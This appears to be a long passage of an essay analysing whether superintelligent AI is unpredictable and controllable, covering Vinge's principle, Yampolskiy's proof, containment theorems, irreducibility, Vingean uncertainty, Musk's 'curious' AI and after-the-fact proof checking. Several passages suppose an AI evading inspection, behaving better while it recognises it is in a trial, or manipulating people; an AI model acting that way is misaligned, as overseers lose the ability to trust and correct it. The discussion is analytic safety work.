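Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue, and hardly anyone is that good. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI whose main contributor was Yudkowsky, makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who builds a superhuman chess program therefore has to give up predicting its exact moves, at least without the help of a machine. Better engineering would not remove this limit, because if the makers could foresee every move, the program would play no better than they do.

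The condition about perfect play excludes games like noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. The entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich when it has too many possible strategies for people to search and its known rules do not let them say for certain what cannot happen. It ranks domains from noughts and crosses, through chess and Go, up to the internet and the real world, but it places noughts and crosses played in the real world above Go. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, explains why. A machine that can only draw on the board might turn its own circuits into a radio, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is silly, but it shows that the condition is nearly always met outside formal games.

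It is less clear from the argument how often predictions would fail. A decent club player can guess many of a grandmaster's moves, because many positions have only one sensible move. Someone who had a 90 per cent chance of guessing each move, independently of the others, would still get a whole game of forty moves right only about once in seventy games. The grandmaster is stronger because of the moves that the club player would not have found, and those are also the moves that the club player is most likely to miss. So a person could predict most of a smarter system's moves and still miss the ones where its intelligence made a difference.

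### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented the imitation argument as a proof. His paper *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if its final goals are known. Yampolskiy thanks Musk, among others, in the paper for partly funding his work on AI safety.

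The proof works by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. Each of these steps relies on an assumption.

The supposition has to mean that the person can predict every decision. Refuting it shows only that the person would get at least one decision wrong, which could be one in a million. Yampolskiy accepts this and says that people may still do better than chance. Two years later, in *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) note that the proof leaves room for predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient. This is the question that matters for safety, because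 people don't need to foresee every move a machine makes if they can tell that none of them will be disastrous.

The next step in the argument, from predicting decisions to making them, depends on how the person predicts them. A reader of Arbital objected that anyone could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by going through its program with pencil and paper. This is true, but the person would learn little about chess that way, and the work would take very long. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who worked through one position a second, without sleep, would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

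So the proof also requires that the person predict the move in time to use the answer, and without a machine. The second condition is artificial, because people have machines. Even someone who is bad at chess can usually learn a chess program's move in advance by giving the same position to a second copy of the program. This is harder with a system that works in the world for days at a time, reacting to messages, prices and people. Its copy would need the same information, including the world's reactions to things the original has not done yet.

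Concluding that a person is as smart as a machine because they could make the same decisions assumes that both want the same thing. If a chess program were altered so that it tried to lose, a person who could predict all its moves would be an expert at losing, which is no help to someone who wants to win. In general, a perfect predictor matches the machine's ability at whatever the machine is trying to do, but that ability may be only a small part of the machine's intelligence, and it may not require much intelligence at all. If a superintelligence wanted only to keep a lamp lit, a child could predict, without being superintelligent, that it would leave the switch on.

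The last step of the proof also defines superintelligence loosely. Deep Blue won the 1997 match but lost the first game, so a system can be better overall and still do worse on particular occasions. As Musk noted, a machine smarter than any one person is not necessarily smarter than all people together. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proof as less than rigorous for this reason in their survey, with the query "definition of superhuman?"

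With these gaps filled, the proof shows only that people working without machines cannot foresee, in time, all the moves of something better than they are at a difficult pursuit. This rules out any safety plan that relies on anticipating each move. It does not support Yampolskiy's further conclusion that unpredictability makes a completely safe AI impossible for ever. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could make sure that every move was legal, because they wrote the part of the program that generated the moves. Whether anyone could build a comparable guarantee against serious harm into a superintelligence is a separate question. The paper quotes Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who both expect a good deal about a future with superintelligence to be predictable.

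### The halting problem and the containment theorem

Writers who argue that AI is unpredictable often also cite theorems from computer science, which are more rigorous than the imitation argument.

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite, stopping if the answer is "runs for ever" and running for ever if the answer is "stops". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

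In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. His theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written, such as how many lines it has. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI. Safety depends on what a system does, so no general method can certify that an arbitrary AI will behave safely on every possible input.

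In the best-known version of this argument, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) asked whether a program could check a superintelligence for danger before letting it act. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then harms people. The new program harms people if and only if T stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem of determining whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. They then assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on an input as complex as the state of the world, and concluded that no single algorithm could contain every such machine.

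In the theorem's sense, a strategy "contains" the machine if it blocks the machine whenever the machine would do harm and lets it act otherwise. The theorem shows that no filter can always do both. A filter that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless is still possible. Provided that someone had defined harm correctly, it would let no harm through, but it would also stop a great many useful actions.

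*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the more basic objection that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Every checker fails on some program, but this does not mean that a single program defeats them all. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

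In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify a simple system, such as a fixed program for noughts and crosses, from its source code and control it fully. His concern is the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues conclude from the same theorem that nobody can check an arbitrary AI after it is built. They therefore propose building AI from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that it always stops.

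The dispute is therefore about whether a superintelligence would be one of the programs that people can analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues think it would not be. Formal proof works for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. CSER replies that engineers could design even a superhuman AI not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary.

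CSER is right about the logic, but AI companies train large neural networks instead of assembling systems from proven parts, and their agents now routinely write and run new programs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow problems may be solvable, for example when developers restrict an agent to a list of approved actions, but finds that this gives no guarantee about general ones. It also notes that checking even a limited system against a precise specification quickly takes more computing than anyone has. For real computers, this limit matters more than undecidability, because their memory is finite and their halting problem is therefore solvable in principle, though not in practice.

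These theorems don't depend on intelligence and apply even to very simple programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a small table of instructions. One such machine, with only five states, runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. As Alfonseca and colleagues noted, about forty other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge did. These machines are far simpler than a pocket calculator, yet people needed decades to predict their behaviour, and they did so one machine at a time.

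So the computability results cannot show that a system becomes less predictable as it becomes smarter. They are also a poor guide to ordinary risk. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people open apps every day. The researchers doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but the theorem cannot support that doubt.

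### Programs with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has described a different obstacle, the amount of work a prediction takes. His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each black or white in the simplest case, that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its neighbours. For some rules, a simple formula gives the pattern after a million steps, but for others there seems to be no shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls such a system computationally irreducible, meaning that even someone who knows the rule and the starting pattern completely can predict it only by going through almost as many steps as the system itself does.

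Wolfram argues that some systems cannot always be predicted faster than they run. Certain automata are universal, meaning they can imitate any computation. If some method could always predict a universal system faster than the system ran, the system could imitate that method, and the method would then have to run faster than itself, which is impossible.

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) applied this idea to AI. He argued that no set of rules can guarantee that an irreducible system will never do anything bad, and that the only way to exclude surprises is to deny the system the full power of computation. But he held that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, features that people can predict even though they cannot predict the whole.

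The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such features in the 256 simplest automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some detail, and checked whether a simpler rule could describe what remained. This worked for 240 of the 256. One automaton, rule 146, produces patterns that look random, but a very simple rule describes where blocks of three black cells appear.

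However, their result for rule 110, the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be irreducible, was much less impressive. They could correctly predict that a certain pattern of five cells would never appear after the start, but this has no obvious use. The predictable features of an irreducible system may not be the ones people care about. With AI, people care about whether the system will do serious harm, and we can't determine from Wolfram's theory whether that is predictable.

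Irreducibility is also a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because it only rules out shortcuts that are faster than running the program. People can still test a copy beforehand, since a second computer can run the program just as fast as the first. It is unclear how far the idea applies to language models. In 2023 Wolfram thought that ChatGPT's computation was mostly "quite shallow", because data passes through the network only once to produce each piece of text. He suspected that feeding the text back in could allow any computation, though in a very long-winded way. Models that reason in writing for hours before answering have since moved some way in that direction.

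### Opponents who adapt to predictions

Prediction can also fail when the predictor is as clever as whoever is being predicted. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, studied perfectly rational players who play the same game repeatedly. In their example, players A and B each turn up one side of a penny. A wins a prize if the pennies match, and B wins it if they don't. When the prize is always a dollar, both players do best to choose at random with equal odds, and both know this, so each can predict the other's odds perfectly.

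Foster and Young then replace the dollar with ice cream, milk shakes and other treats, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. Suppose A spots a pattern and concludes that B will play tails. A will then play tails for certain. But if B is also good at predicting, B will foresee this and play heads, making A's prediction wrong. Both can be right only if at least one of them intends to choose at random. A rational player has a reason to do that only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him, and the chance of such a tie is zero. Their published theorem is that in games like this, players' predictions are badly off a positive fraction of the time, whatever learning method they use.

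The players fail to predict each other because they are in conflict, and greater intelligence plays no part in it. The theorem also applies only to the players, since an outside observer may see clear regularities in their average behaviour. The players learn about each other only by watching each other's moves, whereas AI developers can also train a system, look inside it and run copies of it. The theorem would become relevant if an AI and its overseers wanted different things. An AI that wanted to avoid inspection would have a reason to do whatever its inspectors did not expect, even if it were no smarter than they are.

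### Strategies people would not recognise

Running a copy of a system may show people what it is about to do, but they may not understand what they see. Yudkowsky calls a system "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. The term does not refer to physical confinement. A chess novice cannot contain a strong chess program in this sense, even though the novice knows the program won't reach out and upset the board. A system can be uncontainable without being smarter than people overall. Yudkowsky thinks that most stories of AI programs doing surprising things could be cases of a fairly limited program searching through options that people have trouble considering.

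In a stronger version of the argument, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if someone showed it to them. The LessWrong entry *strong uncontainability* illustrates this with air conditioning. If someone from the tenth century were asked how a person in the twentieth might cool a house, they might suggest moving somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. If they were shown the blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work until they learned how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

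Overseers would then lose much of the benefit of seeing a plan in advance, because they could read every step and approve it without knowing what it would bring about. Sometimes they could find out by trying it, as the tenth-century householder could switch on the machine and feel the cold air, but they could not do this with a plan that can happen only once.

Some people expect a superintelligence to make moves that humans cannot predict, partly because humans poorly understand some of the domains it would act in. The usual example is human psychology, which is very complicated and which people keep finding surprising ways to exploit. They also argue from history that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe.

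But some domains are well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A weaker argument in the entry comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe with room for so many. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, their absence would be even harder to explain, so there are probably limits to what any intelligence can do.

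The historical argument is weaker than it seems, because people in the tenth century were as intelligent as people in the twentieth and lacked only a thousand years of accumulated knowledge. To discover new physics, a machine would probably have to do experiments, which take time and which somebody might notice. But known laws offer less protection than the chemistry example suggests. People invented chess and know all its rules, yet chess programs still surprise them. Programmers still find serious flaws in software that people wrote years earlier. Someone who knows the rules can exclude some outcomes for certain, but can't tell which of the others a cleverer agent could reach.

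It also matters whether people could understand such a strategy once it was explained. The tenth-century householder could have learned the physics behind an air conditioner, but a chimpanzee could not. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) argues that human cognitive abilities are extraordinarily limited, and asks whether human mathematics is too, since people ultimately formulate it in human language. If people are like the chimpanzee, they can follow a superintelligence's reasoning only as the person with pencil and paper follows Deep Blue, step by step without understanding what the steps mean. If they are more like the householder, the machine could explain its plan, but people would still have to work out whether the explanation was honest and complete.

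No agent could be strongly uncontainable if it were confined to a domain as small as noughts and crosses. One possible safeguard is therefore to keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer with so few ways to affect the outside world that it has no interesting options and, above all, no chance to manipulate people. The LessWrong entry leaves open whether, even under the best conditions, anyone could be 80 per cent confident of having contained the system, or only 20 per cent.

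## What people can still predict, and whether that is enough to guide it

Someone playing chess against a much stronger program cannot predict its moves but can be very confident that it will win. Similarly, it is possible to know the outcome of a smarter system's actions without knowing what it will do next. This is directly relevant to premise 4, that people may be unable to control what they cannot predict, because people mostly want to control the outcome.

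### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes being uncertain about a smarter agent's next action but confident about the result it will bring about. For example, Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee all its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the rule by which it chose them.

The entry uses an imaginary second player to show how odd this is. Suppose a forecaster writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. If there are 20 legal moves and the forecaster knows only the rules of chess, the sensible choice is 5 per cent each. These forecasts are vague but well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5 per cent chance are played 5 per cent of the time. The second player, RandomBlue, is a program that chooses each move by lottery, using the forecaster's probabilities for Deep Blue in that position.

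The forecaster makes the same forecast for both players on every move, but opposite forecasts for the game. Deep Blue will almost certainly win, while RandomBlue picks legal moves at random and could lose to a beginner.

A safe with a six-digit code shows where the extra confidence comes from. If one person knows the code and another is guessing, an onlooker who doesn't know it gives every digit a one-in-ten chance of coming next, whoever is at the dial. Yet the onlooker expects the safe to open for the person who knows the code, and gives the guesser one chance in a million. The digit-by-digit forecasts leave out the fact that one person's digits will all be right. In the same way, a forecast of Deep Blue's individual moves leaves out the fact that they will be good. Only someone with limited time to think can expect good moves without knowing which moves are good. A reasoner who could follow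 every line of play to its end would know which were good, so its forecast of the result would follow from its forecast of the moves.

An unexpected move should make a human player less hopeful against Deep Blue but more hopeful against RandomBlue. Suppose a fairly good player gives some move a 1 per cent chance because it looks like a blunder, and Deep Blue plays it. Deep Blue always plays the move it scores highest, so it must have scored this one above all the others, including the player's favourite. The favourite may be worse than it looked, but the odd move had to beat every alternative, so it is most likely much better than it looked, and the player should expect to lose sooner. RandomBlue picks its moves by random draw, so if it plays the same move, it has simply drawn one that had a 1 per cent chance. The move is probably as bad as it looks, and the player should expect to win sooner.

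This reasoning only works if the human is sure which program is playing. The human assigns each move the same probability for both programs, so no single move can show which one it is. The position on the board reveals RandomBlue, because after about fifteen moves it will probably have lost its queen for nothing. Chess players can count the pieces at any time, but people watching an AI run a company or a research programme would have much less evidence, and for a long time they might mistake a failing plan for a brilliant one.

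### Measuring the surprise

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is the difference between a predictor's beliefs before and after seeing something. The usual formula is

S = Σ q(x) log₂( q(x) / p(x) )

Here p(x) is the probability the predictor gave to possibility x beforehand, q(x) is the probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. The result is in bits, and one bit is the surprise of seeing how a fair coin landed. When the predictor sees what happened, q is 1 for that outcome and 0 for the rest, so the formula reduces to log₂(1/p).

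Seeing which of 20 equally likely moves Deep Blue has made therefore carries log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. For the result, take a program with a lead of 800 Elo points over its opponent, roughly the lead a grandmaster has over an ordinary club player. Its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

If we ignore draws, this is a 99 per cent chance of winning, so a win carries only about 0.014 bits of information, while a single move carries about 300 times as much.

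Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. When the predictor is also the system's opponent, the reverse is true of results, because a wider gap makes the system's win less surprising. A win carries one bit of surprise when the players are equal, 0.14 bits when the winner is rated 400 points higher, and 0.014 bits when the winner is rated 800 points higher. The rule also fails for moves once the gap is large, because a forecaster who gives 20 moves equal chances gets 4.3 bits of surprise each time, however strong the program is.

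Bayesian surprise does not indicate whether a move is good news or bad. It also depends on what is being predicted. "AI is unpredictable" could mean that an AI's moves are hard to predict or that their results are, and the second would be much more worrying.

The result is this predictable only when one side is far stronger than the other. Nobody could be sure before the 1997 match that Deep Blue would beat Kasparov. Similarly, if two superintelligences had opposing aims, people might not be able to predict their moves or the winner.

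A forecaster also has to know what the player wants. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves and would guess the same moves for both. His belief that Kasparov is more skilled still lets him predict that Kasparov will win, but only because everyone knows that Kasparov wants to.

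Suppose there is an even chance that someone has secretly altered the program with the 800-point lead so that it tries to lose. A strong player can easily lose on purpose, so the program's chance of winning drops to about 50 per cent, and the result now gives a full bit of information, as it would between equal players. The program is as skilful as before, but its skill no longer helps anyone predict the winner.

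### What Bostrom and Nielsen thought they could foresee

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. He invited Good, Drexler, Bostrom and Nielsen, among others (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Yampolskiy quotes at length from Bostrom's and Nielsen's replies to Vinge.

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. Their predictions might be much less reliable than before, but they could still rule out some possibilities, for instance by using the laws of physics. He was right, but the laws of physics rule out very little that people worry about, since pandemics and nuclear wars are physically possible.

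Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to start colonising space, in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences were competing, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. An economist can use the same kind of reasoning to predict that a firm in a competitive market won't sell at a loss for ever, without knowing anything about its owners.

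He also thought people might be able to make much more detailed predictions from a superintelligence's values. With very advanced technology, it could make the world conform to those values, so anyone who knew them would know roughly what the world would come to look like. Bostrom imagined a fairly small number of plausible value systems. Each corresponds to a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. He called these states attractors and predicted that the world would probably settle into one of them.

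Only the last of these predictions requires knowing the goal. Bostrom could predict space colonisation without knowing the goal because more resources help with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Arbital makes a similar point: people who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. People may therefore be surer of a smarter agent's methods than of its aims.

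The cryptographer Hal Finney (1998) made a more modest claim in the email discussion that accompanied the debate. He granted that people might be like ants compared with the minds that come after the singularity, but thought people could still predict some of those minds' behaviour, as ants can predict some of ours. Ants near a kitchen can predict that people will leave crumbs, but not that they will put out poisoned bait, which matters far more to the ants.

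Bostrom's prediction from values is the only one detailed enough for people to know what kind of future they would get. In his reply he suggested that people could infer a superintelligence's values from what its creators would value. People would create the superintelligences, or perhaps become them, so they should be able to influence those values. But a system may not end up with the values its makers intended. In that case, Bostrom's argument still implies that the system will remake the world to suit itself, but nobody will know in advance what that world will be like.

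Premise 3 therefore gives premise 4 little support by itself. People could predict none of a superintelligence's moves and still get the result they wanted, as long as the superintelligence wanted it too. Musk's hope at Bletchley that people could guide such a system depends on their giving it the right goal and having good reason to believe it has that goal.

### Approving a mind without knowing its moves

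An AI that designs a smarter successor faces the same problem as its human makers did, because it has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection. The paper is a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people would probably build a system that then created a superintelligence or turned itself into one, rather than build a superintelligence directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the earlier system reasoned about the later one.

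Vinge's principle rules out having the parent work out what its successor would do in every situation and check each action. The parent instead needs a general argument that covers all the actions at once. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action will achieve the goal. The parent could then reason as follows:

1. For every action, if the successor takes it, the successor has proved that the action achieves the goal.
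2. Whatever the successor has proved is true.
3. So every action the successor takes achieves the goal.

No particular action appears in the argument, so it fits Vinge's principle. The difficulty is in step 2, because if the successor reasons by the same rules as the parent, the parent has to accept that its own rules never prove anything false. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that such a system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. So a system that accepted that statement for every S could prove everything, including falsehoods.

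Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. The parent can avoid it by using stronger rules than its successor, since a stronger system can show that a weaker one is sound. But each generation then has to reason by weaker rules than the last, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. Soares and Fallenstein mention partial solutions in simplified models, and say that many of the same obstacles appear in early attempts to reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

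Much of this may not apply to the AI that companies now build. Neural networks do not choose their actions by formal proof, and people trust their own reasoning without being able to prove it sound. The agenda is most useful as an exact statement of what a guarantee would require. Someone would have to show that the system will pursue the right goal competently in situations nobody has thought of, without listing what it will do in them. Testing alone cannot show this, because people can only test situations they have thought of.

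### Musk's curious machine

In July 2023, Musk announced a "maximally curious" AI whose goal would be to understand the universe. He thought it would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity", as NBC San Diego quotes him. Two days later, according to Shin (2023) in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, he added that humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

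He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared what he called an inversion problem, in which a system that has learned exactly what is good does the opposite. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him calling this "Waluigi", after the villainous counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi.

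Musk had spent months saying that nobody could predict what would follow superintelligence, but in this proposal he predicted a result from a goal, without predicting any specific actions. The proposal has the right form, because anyone who hopes to guide a smarter system has to reason this way. He called the idea the best he could come up with.

The reasoning is poor, however. Astral Codex Ten points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. A curious machine might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they returned to other experiments, including some in which rats drowned. Shin mentions Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must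 Scream", in which a computer wipes out humanity except for five people whom it keeps alive to torture. The story is not evidence about real machines, but it illustrates how a machine could find people interesting without caring about their welfare.

Comparing humanity with planets and asteroids is also a mistake, because a superintelligence could build things. It would compare humanity with the most interesting thing it could make from the same matter and energy, and humanity is very unlikely to be the more interesting of the two. Astral Codex Ten suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest using few resources. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same objection to Musk's other proposed aim, truth, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.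 They argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to discover truths.

There are two fairly good replies. The first is that matter is plentiful, so a machine that wants raw material can take Jupiter apart and leave Earth alone. People may then only need to be interesting enough to spare, even if their atoms have better uses. The second is that humanity is unique and destroying it would be irreversible. A simulation can be no better than the knowledge that went into it, so a careful researcher keeps the original in case new questions come up. This gives a curious machine a real reason not to kill everyone, but the machine could satisfy that reason by keeping a few million people under observation in a reserve they could never leave. That would be a harsher version of Musk's uber-nanny, and still an existential catastrophe.

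Astral Codex Ten's other main objection is that nobody in 2023 knew how to make an AI maximally curious. Developers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. An AI might discover Mayan cities in the jungle, send probes to the moons of Neptune and pass every test of curiosity because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might prefer the solar system empty, since it could then be certain of knowing everything in it. Or it may be curious about whatever is most complex in the mathematical sense. Random noise is more complex than people by that measure, because noise has no patterns that would allow a shorter description. A page of random letters, for example, takes more data to describe than a page of a novel.

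Arbital suggests that people can infer an agent's goal by looking for a simple description of the results it has produced so far. The curious AI shows the limits of this method, because the goals it might have all fit the record equally well and lead to different results only when the AI has enough power to do things it could not do before.

Some people now find this worry overstated. *Alignment will happen by default*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that developers are largely succeeding in getting language models to do what people intend. The older theory predicted that training a system hard to score well on an imperfect measure would give it values that people don't share. The essay instead describes today's models as really nice and somewhat naive, like the world's smartest 12-year-old, even as companies train them harder and they become more capable. This evidence is relevant because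 a model that has read most of what people have written may settle on the ordinary meaning of "curious" instead of a strange mathematical one. But people can still mostly judge the work of these models, so the evidence is weaker for a system far smarter than its judges.

Musk's fear that an AI's goals could flip to their opposite also looked weak at the time. Astral Codex Ten found that after OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, the model refused to praise him and never flipped to the other side. If goals did tend to flip, a curious AI could also come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

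The most practical objection is that the owner of an AI whose basic goal is curiosity could not correct a mistake. If the AI followed orders instead, its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop when it started cutting people open. Musk did not want to be a dictator and hoped to avoid imposing anyone's values, but by choosing the machine's permanent goal he would have imposed a choice he could not later undo. Astral Codex Ten favours having AI follow orders for now and leaving the debate about ultimate goals until people have better advisers. That assumes developers can make AI follow orders, which also requires instilling a goal. It also leaves whoever gives the orders with a great deal of power.

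### Checking what nobody predicted

People can sometimes check an AI's result afterwards, without having predicted it or trusting the system that produced it. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct a day later.

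Nobody has read all of those lines or could have predicted them. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard has noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge admits he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and warned that his account of them "might make zero sense". Other mathematicians can still rely on the theorem as firmly as on one they have worked through themselves.

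They can do so because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Claude and Alpöge had to search among an enormous number of possible arguments, but a computer checking their proof only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines and the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this checking is done by a small piece of code called the kernel, which could never have found the proof itself. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two of the checkers the communities used also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

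Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean confirms only that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, so people still have to check that this claim is the Riemann hypothesis. The check is short but essential, because a perfect proof of the wrong theorem would have been worthless. It was manageable here because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

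None of these checks depends on what Claude wanted. A valid proof is valid even if its author is trying to deceive the reader. For this kind of work, people can therefore safely use the results of a mind whose moves they cannot predict and whose goals they do not know.

Few of the things people would want a superintelligence to do can be stated exactly. Mathematicians agree on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can write one for "run this hospital well" or "end poverty without doing anything terrible". Musk's genie is dangerous for the same reason, since a checker that compared its actions with the wording of the wish would approve the outcomes the wisher came to regret.

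A proof also contains everything its checker needs, apart from the axioms and the library. The success of a plan depends on facts about the world, including how other people will react, so a good checker has to know much of what the planner knows. It therefore lacks the great advantage of Lean's kernel, which can be far less intelligent than whatever wrote the proof. Soares and Fallenstein compare two military systems. Existing methods could verify that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general that ran a whole war would be a different problem, because a general has far more freedom to use clever strategies that nobody expects. The rules might still forbid particular actions, but obeying them would not show that the general's campaign was a good idea.

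A wrong proof does no harm while people are checking it, but the results of an action often appear only after someone has taken it, and by then it may be too late to reverse. In medicine, people deal with this by testing drugs on a limited number of patients first. Doctors have used many drugs for years without knowing how they work, because trials had shown what the drugs did. Trials let people check effects they can't predict, and they work quite well. But unlike a drug, an AI might be able to recognise that it is in a trial and behave better until the trial is over. Some plans, such as reorganising a country's power grid or releasing a living organism, are also hard to try on a small scale.

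Finally, an action, unlike a proof, can achieve its stated purpose and also do something else. Even the checkers of the Riemann proof had to guard against side effects, because Lean files are programs, and opening one can make a computer run other code. They used an export of the proof that could not run anything. An agent that manages a company's money or writes to its customers cannot be made inert like this, because its job is to affect the world. To check it fully, people would have to look for every effect it had, including those it did not report.

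OpenAI's researchers recognised this difficulty in July 2023, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote, in a passage Shin quotes, that people would not be able to "reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Researchers have since tested how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones. Another option is to give a superintelligence only work that a simple program can check, such as mathematics, or software with an exact specification. Its owners would then have little need to trust it, as long as its answers could reach the world only through the checker. But they would also give up most of what they built it for, because the age of abundance that Musk described to Sunak would need machines that treat patients, run factories and grow food, and no simple program can check that work.

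## How an unpredictable system could become a catastrophic one

Premise 5 in Musk's case is that the possible outcomes include the destruction of civilisation. That possibility is hard to deny, but so are many others. A warning needs a reason to give the possibility of catastrophe some weight. Premise 3 does not provide one, because someone who has no idea what a machine will do can't say whether it will cure cancer or start a plague.

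When nobody knows what a machine will do, treating every outcome as equally likely gives a chance of catastrophe that depends on how the outcomes are listed. The chance is 50 per cent if the machine either destroys civilisation or does not, but it drops to a third if the outcomes are ruin, paradise and not much change, although nobody has learned anything about the machine.

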